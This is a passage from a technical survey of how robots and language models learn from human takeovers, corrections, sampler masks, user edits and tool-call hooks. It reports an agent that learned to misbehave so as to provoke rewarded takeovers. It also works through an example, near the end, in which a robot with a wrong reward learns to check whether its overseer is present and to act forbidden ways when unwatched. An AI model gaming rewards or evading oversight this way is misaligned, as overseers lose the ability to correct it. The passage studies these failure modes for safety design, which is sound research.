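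Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each policy was first cloned from 10,000 labels and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once. The ordinary DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that these tests were too short to be statistically convincing. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the expert had less control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag degraded the labels.

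Human gating requires someone to watch all the time, whereas in *robot-gated* methods the robot asks for help. Ensemble-DAgger trains several networks and calls the expert when their proposed actions vary by more than a fixed threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows that this variation can be a poor guide to danger. In one of its driving examples, the variation did not signal the danger when the car in front turned suddenly. In another, the agent asked for help on a curve it could already handle.

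Their alternative learns a score for how much each action warrants a takeover. Training pushes the score of the human's action towards −1 and, if the agent's current proposal differs from that action by more than a set tolerance, pushes the proposal's score towards +1. The agent asks for help when its proposal scores above a threshold, so it asks less often as it becomes more like the expert. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, another method based on uncertainty.

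### When nobody takes over

Most steps in a typical run are uncorrected, and human-gated DAgger throws them away. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that this makes learning less stable. A policy retrained only on takeovers may behave quite differently from the previous one, so it makes new mistakes in places where nobody has yet corrected it. Their method, *intervention-weighted regression*, copies the robot's own uncorrected actions as well as the human's. It minimises

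*L*(θ) = E_human ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖² + E_robot ‖π(*s*) − *a*‖²

where E_human is the average over takeover steps and E_robot is the average over the rest. The two halves count equally, whatever the size of each set. In a log with 900 robot steps and 100 human steps, each human step therefore has nine times the influence of a robot step.

The extra weight matters because people tend to take over at *bottlenecks*, such as inserting a coffee pod into a machine, where only a precise sequence of movements succeeds. In a simulated task of threading a rod through a ring, the weighted method succeeded 87.3% of the time, compared with 74.7% without the weighting and 75.3% for human-gated DAgger. On a coffee-making task with three operators, the weighted method succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for human-gated DAgger.

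Each method had collected its own takeovers, so the best-performing method might have had better data. Mandlekar and colleagues checked this by training their method on the threading data from the human-gated runs, and it again reached 87.3%. The advantage therefore came mainly from how the method used the data. All these figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they are somewhat optimistic.

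Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, interpret the uncorrected steps differently. If an expert is watching and does nothing, they infer that the robot's action was good enough, though perhaps not what the expert would have done. Their method, *expert intervention learning*, gives each action a learned cost *Q*(*s*, *a*), and the policy picks the cheapest action. Three losses shape the costs:

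- for an uncorrected step, max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*))
- for a robot step just before a takeover, max(0, −*Q*(*s*, *a*))
- for a human step, the sum over other actions *a′* of max(0, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a′*))

Good-enough actions should therefore have a cost of zero or less, bad ones should have a cost above zero, and the human's action should have the lowest cost in its state. An uncorrected action with a cost of −0.3 produces no loss, so the policy may keep it or switch to an action with a lower cost. Intervention-weighted regression would instead train the policy to repeat that uncorrected action exactly.

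Spencer and colleagues also prove that a policy trained only on the expert's recoveries can become close to the best available at copying them and still do arbitrarily badly at staying out of trouble. A policy can learn to stay out of trouble from the losses for good and bad robot steps, without any demonstration, so even an emergency stop would supply enough information.

Their experiment with a small self-driving car shows part of this effect. On a sharp right turn, human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 expert steps and 560 steps in total, while expert intervention learning needed 311 expert steps and 1,120 in total. But the human-gated policy weaved, because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for expert intervention learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. In simulation, however, expert intervention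 learning needed less data than human-gated DAgger.

How reliably silence indicates approval depends on the quality of the supervision. In a robot-gated system, an uncorrected step may mean only that the robot didn't ask for help. An expert may also stay silent because they are patient, distracted or unsure. Spencer and colleagues varied the strictness of a simulated expert and found that an intermediate level worked best. A very strict expert had to supply more labels and kept the learner from visiting useful states, while a very lenient one gave it too little feedback. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a model of when people intervene instead of a fixed rule, which lets the learner use both takeovers and their absence.

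Training on uncorrected steps can also do harm. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept these steps when training robot arms in simulation, but including them made the policy worse on two real tasks, stowing a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag. The researchers think the robot's unaided movements were of lower quality on those tasks, so they trained on the original human demonstrations instead.

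### The seconds before a takeover

People react late, so the robot's mistake usually comes before the first human step. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that their operator took about two seconds to respond, during which the robot made about 15 moves. Intervention-weighted regression would train the robot to copy those moves along with the good ones.

Their system, *Sirius*, treats the last 15 robot steps before each takeover as a separate class. The other classes are full demonstrations, takeovers and ordinary robot steps. The program maximises a weighted version of the cloning objective:

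E [ *w*(*c*) log π(*a* | *s*) ], with *w*(*c*) = *P*\*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)

*P*(*c*) is the share of class *c* in the data, and *P*\*(*c*) is the designer's target share. Sirius sets the target to one half for takeovers and zero for the steps just before them. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest.

Suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains 200 demonstration steps, 100 takeover steps, 60 steps just before a takeover and 640 ordinary robot steps. The target shares are 0.2, 0.5, 0 and 0.3. Dividing each by the actual share gives weights of 1, 5, 0 and about 0.47, so a takeover step has more than ten times the influence of an ordinary robot step.

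Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real assembly or packing tasks. After three rounds of deployment and retraining, its success rate was 8% higher than the best earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware. Performance fell when they treated the steps before a takeover like any other robot steps, or when they gave takeovers much more or much less than half the weight. Each task had only one operator, and the real-robot results come from one training run per method, so different people might need a different window of steps before a takeover.

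They also turned the same information into rewards for an offline learner, which trains on a fixed set of data. The rewards were 1 for success, 0.25 for takeover states and −0.25 for the states just before. That learner did considerably worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that it struggled to estimate values because a human had rescued every run that was going wrong, so the data contained only successes.

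Expert intervention learning also singles out the steps before a takeover, but it marks them as bad instead of ignoring them. The length of the window therefore matters more, because a window that is too long teaches the policy to avoid good actions, whereas in Sirius it discards some useful examples. Spencer and colleagues also used 15 steps, but they chose that number to match how far ahead their robot planned.

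The start of the takeover can also be bad, since the person starts from a position they would never have chosen. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the rule from expert intervention learning that covers both problems. Under this rule, states are bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver gives back control, but the human's actions in those states can still be good examples of how to get out of them.

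### The rejected proposal

During a takeover, the robot's policy can keep proposing actions, though none takes effect. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, store these rejected proposals alongside the human's actions. They first considered giving a reward of 1 for each human step and −1 for each rejected proposal. Value learning requires the state that follows each action, but the state that would have followed a rejected proposal is unknown. The record of each rejected proposal therefore uses the next state that the human's action produced.

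In a preliminary experiment that rewarded only the human steps, the agent learned nothing useful, however much help it received. Every takeover brought reward, so the best policy was to misbehave until the person took control and then keep misbehaving. This reverses the off-switch problem, because the agent gained from interruptions and learned to provoke them.

*Proxy value propagation* avoids the problem by setting the values directly. For each takeover step, with human action *a*_H and rejected proposal *a*_R, the loss is

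(*Q*(*s*, *a*_H) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, *a*_R) + 1)²

No next state appears in it. A second loss then spreads these values to all the other steps, using the Q-learning target without a reward:

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*))²

This pair of labels resembles the double record, except that both numbers express the human's judgement and neither is an outcome.

In a driving simulator, Peng and colleagues trained a policy for 40,000 steps, 14,600 of them controlled by a person, and it then completed 86% of its test drives. Policies trained with intervention-weighted regression and human-gated DAgger completed 47% and 5%, although people had controlled the car for more than 35,000 steps with each method. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learner with access to the reward, reached 70% after a million steps. Without the second loss, the success rate of Peng and colleagues' policy fell to 22%. These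 are again results for the best saved policies, and the researchers repeated the human experiments only a few times because of the effort involved.

The agent's behaviour also affected the quality of the corrections. In another simulator, success dropped from 73% to 20% when the agent sampled its actions from a distribution. The car then jittered so much that people struggled to respond in time.

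This method has difficulty with late reactions. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent steers the car towards a wall without being corrected until it gets there. The human's action at the wall has a value of 1, so the target for the agent's earlier mistake is 0.9. The method pushes only the agent's proposals during the takeover towards −1. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explicitly model human delay.

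The table shows these differences for a hypothetical log of 70 ordinary robot steps, 10 robot steps just before a takeover and 20 human steps. The percentages are shares of the training weight, excluding any initial demonstrations.

| Method | 70 ordinary robot steps | 10 steps before the takeover | 20 takeover steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 43.75% | 6.25% | 50% |
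| Sirius | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Expert intervention learning | Cost at most 0 | Cost above 0 | Human's action is the cheapest |
| Proxy value propagation | Value passed back from the next state | Value passed back from the next state | Human's action 1, rejected proposal −1 |

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) tests a later version of the method on real robots. This version adds a cloning loss on the human's actions but still doesn't copy the uncorrected steps, because an action that nobody stopped may cause trouble later. A four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot each took about 15 minutes to learn either to avoid collisions or to follow a person, with no prior training or reward function.

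### When the human acts badly

All the methods in the table treat the human's action as good. If a startled operator swerves much further than necessary, the policy learns to swerve too. Peng, Mo and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that poor human behaviour damages learning. In the almond-scooping task, Smith and colleagues also trained policies on corrections from people with little experience controlling robots. With human-gated DAgger, full task success fell to 0% in both conditions they tested.

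*RLIF* (2023) uses the human's decision to take over as its reward signal, with each takeover counting as a negative reward. The learner therefore tries to act so that nobody needs to step in, and it doesn't have to copy what the person did afterwards. The method doesn't depend on the human being an expert.

For example, suppose the robot's step into a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. With γ = 0.99, a mistake that always leads to a takeover 14 steps later has a value of about −0.87. A harmless action from the same stretch will also appear in runs without a takeover, so its average value will be closer to 0. The learner can therefore find a mistake that is corrected late, without using a fixed window, but it needs enough runs to compare the actions.

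*RLIF* trains on the human's and the robot's steps together, which an existing off-policy algorithm, RLPD, could do without modification. People may drive badly after taking over, but the method still relies on them to take over at sensible moments. An operator who steps in out of habit penalises good behaviour, and one who never looks at a certain corridor makes that corridor attractive to the robot, as a penalised record would.

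Where a task reward is available, it can be used to judge the human's action too. *HIL-SERL*, a robot-learning system from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses this approach. *ReF-HIL* (2026) explains that HIL-SERL puts both demonstrations and takeovers into stores of past experience for an off-policy learner. A takeover step is then treated like any other executed-action record. If an operator's clumsy grip makes the robot drop a part, the lost reward lowers the value of that grip. The learner can also surpass the operator by discovering a higher-value action. Off-policy learning avoids the bias of the executed-action record, but the critic may still have to guess the values of the robot's rejected proposals.

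*ReF-HIL* shapes the critic's estimates near the human's actions. Its tests covered five tasks on a real robot arm, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Training for each task began with 20 successful demonstrations.

Researchers use takeovers to train large robot policies, many of which are *vision-language-action models* that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes three recent methods for learning from human help. RaC trains a policy directly on human corrections so that it learns to recover from errors in long tasks. ConRFT combines behavioural cloning with Q-learning. HAPO uses interventions to align the model's actions and help it avoid unsatisfactory movements. As with smaller policies, a correction can be an example to copy, data for estimating value or a sign of what to avoid. Language-model agents can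 also learn from expert corrections, though it is harder to say what counts as one action.

With complex robots, a single action may come from both the human and the policy. Smith and colleagues mention a training system in which a person moves the robot's arm while the policy controls its hand, so the executed command combines human and robot components at every step.

### Blended control

*BlenDAgger* goes further and mixes the two parties' commands within each component. When a person intervenes, the robot executes

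*ã* = (1 − α) *a*_H + α *a*_R

where α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. The share is larger when the two commands point in similar directions and the policy is in a familiar situation. It gets smaller when the person pushes harder on the controls. The program calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation.

Suppose the robot proposes moving right at 0.2, the person commands a move left at −0.8, and α is 0.25. The arm moves at 0.75 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.55. The designer could record the proposed 0.2, the human's −0.8 or the executed −0.55, which neither party chose. *BlenDAgger* records the executed action.

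A robot trained on the blended action learns part of its own mistake, but repeated corrections can still bring it close to the human's action. If it learns the blend perfectly, it will propose −0.55 next time, and the same human command and α will then give a blend of −0.74. The remaining gap to the human's action shrinks to a quarter in each round, so the policy approaches −0.8 in stages. This assumes that someone keeps correcting it. If the operator stops once the movement looks acceptable, the policy will remain somewhere between its original action and the human's.

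Smith and colleagues tested the choice of label on a simulated coffee-making task. The table shows how often the policy succeeded without help after each of the first three rounds.

| Executed during a takeover | Recorded | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's action | Human's action | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blend | Human's action | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Blend | Blend | 8% | 15% | 27% |

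By the third round, most of the improvement came from *executing* the blend. Recording the blend instead of the human's command added four percentage points, about as much as the result varied between training runs. The choice of which action to record seemed to matter more in the first two rounds. The comparison covers one task, so it gives only weak support for recording the executed action.

Blending probably helped because the changes of control were 57% smoother than with human-gated DAgger and the corrected movements were 14% closer to ones already in the training data. A fixed α of one half did nearly as well as some versions of the more elaborate rule, reaching 15% in the third round. But with the fixed share, people needed 1.15 seconds to get the robot to follow their command closely, which is too long when an operator is trying to prevent a collision. Under the full rule, they needed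 0.2 seconds.

On the real tasks, *BlenDAgger* succeeded in 70% of cupboard tests and 50% of almond tests, compared with 40% and 15% for human-gated DAgger. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, with corrections given by trained demonstrators from the research team. With corrections from the 14 inexperienced participants, *BlenDAgger* did better than human-gated DAgger in three of four comparisons, and it improved the almond-scooping policy that human-gated corrections had ruined, but the improvements were smaller than with trained demonstrators. Mixing in the robot's command can reduce the effect of a poor correction, but it also weakens a good one.

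## Which action counts when the agent is a language model

A blended motor command is one command at one moment, but a language model's output can be divided into actions in several ways. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and training code can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. A user who reads the finished answer would call the whole answer the action. A model that works as an agent also writes *tool calls*, which are requests for another program to run a command or change a file. Sampling software can rule out tokens, users can rewrite answers, and programs can alter tool calls, so a designer has to decide what to record at each level.

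### Tokens that the sampler rules out

At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. The sampling software often discards most of them. *Top-k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps tokens from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches *p*. Either way, the software scales up the remaining probabilities.

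Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the software keeps only the first two, sampling them with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. This is ordinary masking if the training code uses the same two probabilities. If the code still uses 0.5 and 0.3, the ratio of training to sampling probability is 0.8 for both tokens. Over an answer of 100 such tokens, the ratio is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion, so an importance weight for the whole answer would leave it with almost no effect on training.

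Without importance weights, the update has the same baseline problem as a policy gradient that records the overseer's actions. The average score of the sampled tokens is (0.125, 0.075, −0.15, −0.05) instead of zero. Adding a positive constant to every advantage therefore pushes the policy towards the tokens the sampler keeps, and a negative constant pushes it towards the tokens the sampler excludes.

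Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. It concerns the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across tokens. If the sampler favours probable tokens more than the policy does, as top-k and top-p do, a positive constant lowers the entropy and a negative one raises it, at least for small updates. A sampler that flattens the probabilities reverses both effects.

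Such a constant can arise even when nobody adds one. A common training method samples several answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, so the advantages sum to zero across answers. But the loss often averages over tokens rather than answers. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. The average advantage per token is (100 × 0.5 − 300 × 0.5) / 400 = −0.25. Long answers fail more often, so the average token tends to have a negative advantage, and training pushes the policy away from the sampler.

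*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a remedy called Keep Sampling Mask. The sampling software saves which tokens it ruled out at each position, and the training code applies the same mask to the learner's probabilities. In the example, both programs then give the two kept tokens probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, so the ratio is 1. The scores of these tokens become (0.375, −0.375, 0, 0) and (−0.625, 0.625, 0, 0), and their average is zero again. DeepSeek-AI wanted to keep top-p sampling during training because it prevents very improbable tokens from becoming training targets. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also masked the policy with a top-p vocabulary, but took that vocabulary from a copy of the policy that was updated only periodically.

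Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the correction. They recomputed the set of kept tokens instead of saving it, and the recomputed set omitted the sampled token in only about 0.06% of cases. Their main test used a model with 2 billion parameters, mathematics problems, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. When they counted unfinished answers as failures and ignored the top-k and top-p truncation, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. With the correction, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

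Leaving the unfinished answers out of the loss moved the entropy in the other direction, because the average token then had a positive advantage. The unfinished answers still lowered the group's average reward but no longer contributed negative advantages. With untruncated sampling, the entropy was nearly the same whether unfinished answers were included in the loss or left out.

Importance weights for single tokens hardly helped. Under truncation, the ratio at each position is the total probability of the kept tokens, 0.8 in the example, whichever token the software draws. Multiplying by this ratio shrinks the drift but doesn't change its direction. In the experiments, the kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average, and the weights left 98% of the difference between the two treatments. The mismatch can also go undetected. vLLM, a program for generating text, returns the probabilities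 from before truncation by default, so a training program that relies on them calculates a ratio of 1 and makes no correction.

A model with 9 billion parameters had 78.7% accuracy after 20 training steps without the correction. Ten more uncorrected steps lowered accuracy to 75.3%, while ten corrected steps raised it to 84.2%, though part of that gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps. Wang and colleagues also surveyed technical reports and public training recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed the sampler, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch, but most reports on large models did not disclose the sampler.

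### When two programs disagree about the same token

Even without truncation, the sampling and training probabilities can differ because one program generates text as fast as possible and another computes the gradient more precisely. The two programs use the same parameters but round and add numbers differently.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this effect from the changes caused by learning. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the training program gave it 0.4, and an update then raises the latter to 0.44. The full ratio is

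0.44 / 0.5 = (0.44 / 0.4) × (0.4 / 0.5) = 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88

PPO is meant to limit the first factor, the update ratio. The second factor is the mismatch ratio. The update made the token more likely, but a program that used only 0.88 would treat the token as having become less likely.

Most mismatches between the sampler and the trainer are tiny, but a few can ruin a training run. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes answers in which a single token had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and as little as 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens differed by about 0.001. Importance weighting delayed the collapse by only a few steps, and the developers then turned to strict filtering of the data.

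Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* why rounding can cause larger errors for improbable tokens. If rounding changes each token's raw score by at most ε, the error in the log-probability of a token with probability *p* is at most about 2ε(1 − *p*). This limit is 0.02ε for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1.98ε for one with a probability of 0.01. The errors also tend to be in one direction, because the generating program draws a rare token more often when it overestimates that token's probability. The rare tokens in the data therefore tend to be ones whose probability it overestimated.

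Their remedy makes both programs discard any token whose probability is less than about 2.3 millionths of the most probable token's. They would keep all four tokens from the earlier example. Both programs then rescale the remaining probabilities, much as with a sampling mask, but here the purpose is to exclude rounding errors.

Pruning changes what the model optimises, and Li and colleagues bound the resulting change in expected reward by

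maximum reward × number of tokens × largest share of probability removed at any position

For an answer of 16,384 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is 0.016 if at most one millionth is removed. If one ten-thousandth is removed, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues consider the removed share negligible in practice.

They tested the method on mathematics with a model of 14 billion parameters and answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Plain training soon collapsed, while training with the pruned vocabulary remained stable. Pruning combined with a form of importance weighting gave the best result, beating plain training's highest score by 26.55%, so that gain can't be attributed to pruning alone.

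A designer can also drop whole answers. DeepSeek-AI drops an answer when its advantage is negative and its sampling and training probabilities differ too much on average, reasoning that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by mistakes it would hardly make now. *CARM* (2026) tested the restriction to negative advantages, using its own measure of mismatch. A model with 9 billion parameters scored 75.63% on competition mathematics when mismatched answers were dropped regardless of advantage, and 60.28% when only those with negative advantages were dropped. On a programming benchmark, the scores were 50.58% and 42.22%. A successful answer can thus be a poor training example if the current policy would be unlikely to write it.

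### Answers that a user edits

When someone corrects a draft email and sends it, the draft is the proposed action and the corrected email is the executed one. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, set out three ways to learn from the two texts:

- Supervised training copies the edited text, as behavioural cloning copies an expert.
- Preference training treats the edited text as the better of the two.
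- Cost-based training assigns the original draft a cost that grows with the number of changes, like the distance penalty under projection.

For preference training they use *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. With *x* for the request, *y* for the draft and *y′* for the edited text, it maximises

log σ( β log [π(*y′* | *x*) / π_ref(*y′* | *x*)] − β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] )

Here π_ref is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the edited text becomes more likely relative to the draft. The words before the first edit cancel out, because both texts contain them in the same context. They don't cancel out in supervised training, so it also reinforces the parts of the draft that the user left alone.

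The methods depend on different assumptions about the user. Supervised training works well if people fix everything. If they stop halfway, the model learns to produce half-corrected text. Misra and colleagues show that their error bound then includes a term proportional to 1 − *q* that more data can't remove, where *q* is the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible answer. Preference training can learn from partial fixes, but the edits must favor better text in the right proportion. If the ideal policy gives one text three times the probability of another, users must be three times as likely to edit the worse text into the better one as the reverse. The data must also cover the kinds of answers that the trained model might give.

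In their experiments, a small model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model played the user. A thorough user edited for every item on a hidden list of preferences, while a partial user edited for only some. Every test used a thorough user. The table shows the average number of edits relative to draft length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
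|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, preference training did better than supervised training when the training data came from the partial user. When the edits were thorough, each method did better on one task. Models trained on preferences, with or without the supervised loss, tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, so the researchers had to trim the repetitions before scoring. Using both losses worked best on summaries but did not help on emails with partial edits. The researchers did not test cost-based training because it was hard to implement.

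The simulated user had hidden preferences but no hidden facts about the subject, whereas real editors often have both. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied a product that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information that the model's input did not support. A doctor who adds a laboratory result from another system makes the note more complete, but a model trained on that note learns to supply laboratory results it has never seen. This error is similar to the self-delusion of sequence models.

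The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from the public records of 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries. Training one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, on the edited text raised its summaries' overlap with the medical terms in the clinicians' summaries from 0.25 to 0.38, but lowered their factual accuracy score from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

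To fix this, they split each edit into its smallest meaningful changes and had GPT-5.5 check each one against the patient's earlier notes. They then undid the unsupported changes and trained on the result, a text that neither the model nor the editor had produced. The models kept much of their improvement, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a small check by nurse practitioners, the notes supported the untrained model's summary better than that of the model trained on raw edits in 8 of 10 cases. In 9 of 10 cases, they supported the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well as the untrained model's.

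The filter makes mistakes. In one comparison, its judgments about whether a change had support matched clinicians' judgments 78% of the time. Some changes may also have looked unsupported only because the public records were incomplete. Jeong and colleagues tested only supervised training, but preference training on the raw pairs would have the same problem, because it would rank the note with the unseen result above the honest draft.

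### Tool calls that a program rewrites

Software for running agents lets developers alter a tool call after the model has written it. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* documents this for agents based on its model Claude. A *hook* is code the developer writes that runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. It can allow the call, block it, ask the user or replace its contents. In the documentation's example, Claude asks to write a file, and the hook adds "/sandbox" to the front of the path so the file ends up in a protected folder.

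Anthropic's software shows Claude the reason when a hook blocks a call, but a hook can rewrite a call and let it run without giving a reason. In the sandbox example, the tool's result names the new path, so the model has evidence of the change. But a second hook can replace a tool's output before Claude receives it. A developer who used such a hook to restore the old path in the output would remove that evidence and make the correction silent.

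If a designer later trains a model on the transcript, the alternatives from the road junction return.

| Call in the transcript | Tokens that the loss includes | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote it | The whole call | Proposed-action record |
| As the hook rewrote it | The whole call | Executed-action record |
| As the hook rewrote it | Only the model's own tokens | A mixture of the two |
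| Either version | None of the call | Dropped step |

The last two rows use a *loss mask*, the usual way to exclude text that the model didn't write. For a policy gradient, the training program minimises

−Σ *m*ₜ *A*ₜ log π(*y*ₜ | all text before *y*ₜ)

where *A*ₜ is the advantage of token *y*ₜ, and *m*ₜ is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if a user, a tool or a hook did. Masked text stays in the context, so the model can still use a tool's result to decide what to write next. Without the mask, a successful run would also raise the probability of the tool's output, and the model might learn to invent results instead of waiting for them.

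A designer may need both a sampling mask, which removes options that the model could have chosen at one position, and a loss mask, which removes whole positions from the update.

Training on the executed-action record can be dangerous here. Anthropic's documentation lists inserting credentials as one use of hooks. If a hook adds a password to a call and the loss includes the rewritten call, the model learns to write the password. Training on the proposed-action record avoids this, but the model may come to rely on the hook.

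The mixture in the third row has a less obvious flaw. Suppose the model wrote the path "notes.txt" and then the file's contents, and the overseer added "/sandbox" in front of the path. The contents now follow text that wasn't in the model's context when it wrote them, so the training program may give them different probabilities than the sampler did, even though the loss includes only tokens the model wrote. Keeping the original call in the transcript avoids this mismatch.

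An expert can also replace a call in the middle of a longer task. Suppose a coding agent searches the wrong folder in its third call, and an engineer replaces its fifth call with one that leads to the solution. If the task earns a reward of 1, a policy gradient without a baseline makes the mistaken search more likely too, because it credits the third call for a success that depended on the engineer's correction. Masking the fifth call keeps the engineer's choice out of the policy gradient, but the third call still gets credit. The model also learns nothing from the engineer's choice unless the designer adds a separate imitation loss for that call, as in DAgger.

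## Whether the agent should be told it was corrected

Suppose the engineer who replaced the coding agent's fifth call wants the agent to know about it. The engineer could add the new call to the training data, lower the reward for the old one, leave a note that the agent reads before its sixth call, or explain at the start which calls are unacceptable. All four could count as telling the agent, but they affect different parts of the system, so an argument for one may not support the others.

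### Four ways of telling

| What the designer provides | Where it goes | What the robot can learn at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| The executed action | The update rule | Waiting earns 1 |
| A penalty | The update rule, through the reward | Proposing to cross costs something |
| A flag, or the executed action | The policy's input at the next step | The overseer is on duty and has just changed the proposal |
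| The overseer's rule | The policy, before it chooses | Crossing is not available here |

None of these includes the −20 that would result from crossing. A penalty of 5 gives the robot a reason not to propose crossing, but it would do the same if crossing were harmless and the overseer merely disliked it. The executed action alone contains no information about crossing. If the designer also stores the proposal, a program can estimate which proposals the overseer changes, as some of the bandit learners did with compliance data.

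A flag arrives too late to affect the corrected step, so it helps only if the correction reveals something that still matters afterwards. If the overseer's decision depends only on what the agent already observes, the flag adds nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues similarly conclude that the agent doesn't need to see their shield's internal state if the safety rule concerns only the current situation and the latest observation reveals everything the shield needs to track.

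In the wet-road example, the robot can use a flag to infer the weather. Suppose a trip has two stretches with the same weather, and the overseer leaves after the first. The robot proposes driving fast on the first stretch. If the flag shows that the overseer changed this to "slow", the road is wet, so the robot should drive slowly on the second stretch and earn 2. If the flag stays off, the road is dry, and the robot can drive fast and earn 10. With the flag, it averages 6 on the second stretch. Without the flag or any other sign of the weather, its best choice is to drive slowly, which earns 3.5 on average.

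The same kind of flag can help a robot misbehave. Suppose the reward function wrongly gives 10 for crossing a junction, and the robot passes ten junctions a day. The overseer works four days in five and blocks every crossing on those days. A robot that can't tell the days apart averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 for each proposal to cross, less than the 4 it gets for a detour, so it always takes the detour and earns 40 a day. Suppose the robot instead has a flag that stays on until the evening after a correction, and it proposes crossing whenever the flag is off. On a supervised day it waits once, takes nine detours and earns 37, and on an unsupervised day it crosses ten times and earns 100. The average is 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 100 = 49.6, so training rewards the robot for testing whether anyone is watching. With the correct reward of −20 for crossing, testing would lower its average reward.

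Researchers more often give the agent the overseer's rule as a mask, which is a list of permitted actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that wraps an environment and supplies a mask at every training step. In a grid world where the agent could slip into lava, agents with the mask earned high rewards early and had few safety violations. An agent without it also reached a reasonable reward but kept entering the lava throughout training.

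A mask covers only the current state. An agent that knew the whole rule and could plan ahead could also work out where the overseer would act next. If the rule changes, the agent still has to relearn, even with a correct mask. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recomputed a shield every 1,000 episodes from the data collected so far. Apart from occasional random exploration, their agent chose the best action the current shield allowed. In three of five environments, its reward dropped after a shield update and recovered as the policy adapted.

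### Reasons to tell and reasons to stay silent

One reason to tell the agent it was corrected is that an update rule that receives the executed action can attribute the outcome to the action that caused it. But crediting the action the agent proposed is also accurate while the overseer stays, and using the executed action biases on-policy learners. Penalizing the agent for being corrected can also reduce the number of corrections, as it did in the balancing benchmark, although fewer corrections may only mean that the agent has found places without supervision.

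The remaining reason is that a silent overseer may give the agent no cause to stop proposing actions that the overseer always repairs, which becomes a problem when the overseer leaves. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a shield's guarantee applies to the filtered action and not to the policy itself, so the shield has to stay in place.

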